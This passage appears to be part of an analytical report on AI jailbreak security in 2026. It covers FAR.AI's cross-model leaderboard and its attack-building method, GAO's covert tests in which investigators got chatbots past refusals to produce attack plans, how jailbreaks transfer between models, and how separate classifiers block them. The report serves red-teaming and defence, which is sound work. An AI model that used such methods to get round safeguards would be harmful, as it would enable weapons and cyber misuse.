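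For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports, grade them and alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Everyone would keep the finding confidential long enough for developers to fix the problem. The researcher could then publish it and receive a bounty paid by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received and how quickly each developer had fixed them.

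The template for reporting jailbreaks is CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled software flaws affecting several companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

A clearinghouse would create some risk, because each extra recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. It also couldn't give a technique one CJS level for all developers, because the same prompt might be CJS-0 on a small model that can give little help with hacking and critical on the strongest model available. Grading each model separately would stop the developer of the small model from citing its own low rating as a reason not to share the technique.

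### Where the scale stood in December 2026

In late November, Anthropic still described CJS on its page as an early draft. The company had begun using similar language, as in its September statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks. OpenAI applied its own criteria to GPT-6 Astra.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system, the clearest step so far towards a common standard. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic and the three companies Anthropic named as drafting partners, so the new system may have grown out of CJS, but it is unclear whether it will replace CJS. OpenAI and Meta also belong to the Forum, so its proposal has a better chance of wide adoption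 than a scale published by Anthropic.

No government has publicly rated a jailbreak on the CJS scale or said which level would lead it to act. The White House's framework for reviewing new models may refer to such a scale, but the framework's text is secret.

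## Testing several developers' safeguards with the same methods

Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each tested safeguards in their own way, so their results can't show whether two companies' models share a weakness. That requires trying the same attacks on both. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, which compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

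### One set of attacks for four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each attack was a script that did not adapt to the model's replies. The team sent the attacks to the models through the companies' APIs, mostly at high reasoning settings, which tend to make models harder to jailbreak.

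The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas. Half openly stated a harmful purpose. The other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, so they were harmful whether or not they stated a purpose. The cyber requests covered topics such as malware, stolen passwords and network intrusion.

To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that succeeded at least half the time were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded at least half the time were tried on all 72. An attack counted as universal in an area if it worked on at least 54 of the 72. Automated graders decided whether an answer was helpful, relevant and specific enough. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the published counts are probably too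 low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what the team spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks the team found in it. For the other two models, in which the team found none, the cost is a statistical lower limit. It applies only to someone using FAR.AI's toolkit, which is counted as free in this calculation.

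GPT-5.5 also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but UK AISI's experts, using other methods, had found universal cyber jailbreaks for both it and GPT-5.6. A leaderboard score of zero therefore means that a model resists common, fixed attacks. That resistance should stop casual misuse but not a skilled team that keeps adapting.

### Cyber results and biological results

FAR.AI also calculated a stricter cost for each area. It imagined an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and then tests the promising ones on about 100, stopping at the first that proves reliable:

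$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}$$

The calculation treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery, so it rates a model with ten versions of one weakness as harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
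| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the cost of a universal jailbreak was above $14,200 in every area. Biology was the only area in which all four models resisted universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscured this by stating that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and none was universal in biology. Hand-built attacks had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI evidently fixed that weakness between versions, but the other four areas remained about as vulnerable or became more so.

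According to the announcement, a cyber jailbreak on Grok cost $24, which made cyber Grok's weakest area. Under the stricter calculation, cyber was the most expensive to jailbreak of the four areas where safeguards broke. The results probably differ because the stricter method discounts near-duplicates and attacks that barely reach the 75% bar. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a criminal group in either case, but the results don't support a claim that cyber safeguards are weaker than chemical ones.

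The cyber results support narrower conclusions than those from UK AISI's tests. FAR.AI scored written answers and did not give the models tools, so a universal jailbreak of Grok shows that it will answer most harmful questions about hacking, not that it will carry out an attack. The team also did not check whether the answers were correct or gave an attacker anything new. But the 75% threshold may exclude dangerous jailbreaks, since an attacker may need only one working exploit.

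### A minimum standard for safeguards

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 building blocks, alone or combined, can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor, so a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails lacks protections that competitors already use. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding a developer's instructions.

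FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It suits both uses because it takes few resources to check and relies on defences that already exist. Its main weakness is that it doesn't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses, so a government that adopted it alone would reward developers for blocking defenders. Adding a limit on such refusals would fix this.

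FAR.AI sent the companies its unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors. None of the four appears to have publicly disputed the results since. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, which uses its own set of attacks, also placed Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A newer model, Grok 4.7 High, has since reached third place in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. That suggests SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards, though a good score on F5's test does not guarantee one on FAR.AI's.

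### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its scenarios mainly concerned physical attacks rather than hacking. Two involved explosives, and two involved attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and the other with firearms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. Investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

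GAO judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan. If all four had the same chance of failing, that chance would have to be above about 47% for four failures in four tests to happen more than roughly 5% of the time ($0.47^4$ is about 0.05). The tests are therefore decent evidence that a persistent person could often succeed in spring 2026, but they can't be used to rank the companies.

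Differences between the tests may partly explain why Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models passed FAR.AI's. GAO's task was easier for attackers in some ways, because its investigators could change their approach for hours and needed only one plan, whereas FAR.AI's scripts had to work on 54 of 72 requests. GAO also tested older models, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and all four companies told the office that they had since improved their safeguards.

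The tests also show that the measured capability gain depends on the measure used. In the summary published with *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The gain would be large if measured by how long tasks take, but small if measured by which tasks an attacker can complete, because a patient attacker could have assembled the same plan from public sources. The same is true in cyber, where a model that finds a known type of flaw in an afternoon may let an attacker act before the victim installs the patch.

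GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, is due to lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

### Which jailbreaks carry over

In early experiments, jailbreak prompts developed on small open models often worked on larger closed ones too, perhaps because companies train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse.

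The leaderboard gives more recent evidence. FAR.AI ran the same 500 hand-built attacks on every model, and 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two groups must overlap, because together they contain more than 500 attacks:

$$385 + 231 - 500 = 116$$

At least 116 attacks therefore worked on both Grok and Gemini, though perhaps in different areas of misuse. These were at least half of the attacks that worked on Gemini, and the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model. None of the 500 attacks was universal on Fable 5 or Sol, so an attack that worked on Grok transferred to at most one of the other three companies' models ($T \leq 1/3$ in the notation used earlier).

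Timm and colleagues also found that some building blocks raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in almost every area, while others helped in some cases but not others. A company that learns of a jailbreak in a competitor's model therefore has good reason to test its own, but it can't know in advance whether the jailbreak will work.

0DIN, which collects jailbreaks professionally, runs its library against 26 models and still sees known attacks succeed widely. In 2026, 36% of 1,385 attempts worked on GPT-5.4 and 34% on Grok 4.20, while 18% of 1,683 worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates don't cleanly measure how well attacks transfer between models, because researchers may have found some of the attacks on the same models that 0DIN later tested. 0DIN's results also rank an OpenAI model as less resistant than a Google one, the opposite of FAR.AI's order. The two organisations tested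 different versions with different attacks, so a company's place in one ranking is weak evidence about its products in general.

### How separate classifiers can weaken transfer

When a company relies mainly on refusal training, an attacker only needs a prompt that the model won't refuse. The same prompt may work on another company's model if it has the same weakness. A classifier separate from the model adds another obstacle. Each company builds its classifier from its own rules and examples, so a prompt that neither model refuses may get past only one company's classifier.

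Suppose two companies each protect a model with refusal training and a separate filter, and a technique gets past each model's refusal training on 80% of requests. The technique was developed against the first company's filter and passes it 90% of the time, but it passes the second company's filter only 10% of the time. If the layers act independently, the technique works on $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of requests at the first company and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 8\%$ at the second. A tester would conclude that the technique doesn't transfer, although both models have the same underlying flaw.

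FAR.AI's data fit this explanation fairly well. The team also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the companies' systems blocked before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's system blocked all of them. Sol's blocked 81% of the technical cyber requests and 94% of the openly malicious ones, while Gemini's and Grok's blocked no cyber requests. All four systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests.

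In nine of the 20 combinations of model and area, the system blocked most of the plain requests, and the team found no universal jailbreak. It found universal jailbreaks in eight of the other 11. The three exceptions were Sol's results for chemical, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, where OpenAI's other layers of protection must have stopped the attacks. This is only a correlation, and companies that build good filters probably also put more effort into their other safeguards. But the team found universal jailbreaks in Google and SpaceXAI models where they didn't filter heavily and none where they did, which is hard to explain by differences between companies alone.

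*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of UK AISI, supports the view that the safeguards around a model matter more than its general ability. Davies reported that testers could break every system, but the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He also reported that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

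Classifiers do not rule out transfer, because companies may train them on the same published jailbreaks and so leave the same gaps. An attacker can also reuse a search method. The automated attack that UK AISI reported in February 2026 repeatedly queries a live system and adjusts its prompt according to what gets through. If the finished prompt fails against another company's filter, the attacker can run the search again there. FAR.AI left such adaptive methods out of its first version because they cost much more to run, so its results do not show whether these methods would work equally well on all four models.

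### Open-weight models and the four-to-seven-month lag

All of these defences depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a private copy, so the developer can't filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can often remove it with further training. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

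Open models are the free alternative against which people measure how much capability a closed model adds. One of them, Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in Amazon's examples as Fable 5 did. A stronger closed model gives attackers extra capability only until open models catch up.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between the leading open-weight model and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model the institute tested, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, though this result is weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind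 on the short tasks and further behind on the network attack, so the four-to-seven-month range describes only the leading open model.

*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had given a similar figure of five to seven months. The institute made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

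If an ability first appears in a closed model and reaches an open one $L$ months later, even perfect safeguards can keep it scarce for only $L$ months. A recall that begins $t$ months after the ability first appeared can keep it scarce for at most another $L - t$ months. Anthropic first offered Mythos-level cyber ability to selected partners in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match it between August and November. So if the US government had made the June recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 permanent, it would have kept that level of ability scarce for roughly another two to five months.

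This estimate could be too short, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump on schedule. The estimate could also be too long, because attackers don't have to wait for an open model if a closed one of similar ability has weak safeguards. FAR.AI didn't measure how good Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are at hacking, but an attacker could have jailbroken either for less than $600.

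Even a few months can be valuable, because defenders with early access to a closed model can find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, and those flaws stay patched. Developers also keep releasing stronger models, so there is always some ability that only closed models have. If the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. Safeguards on the newest models can keep attackers from using this extra ability, but not the abilities that open models already have.
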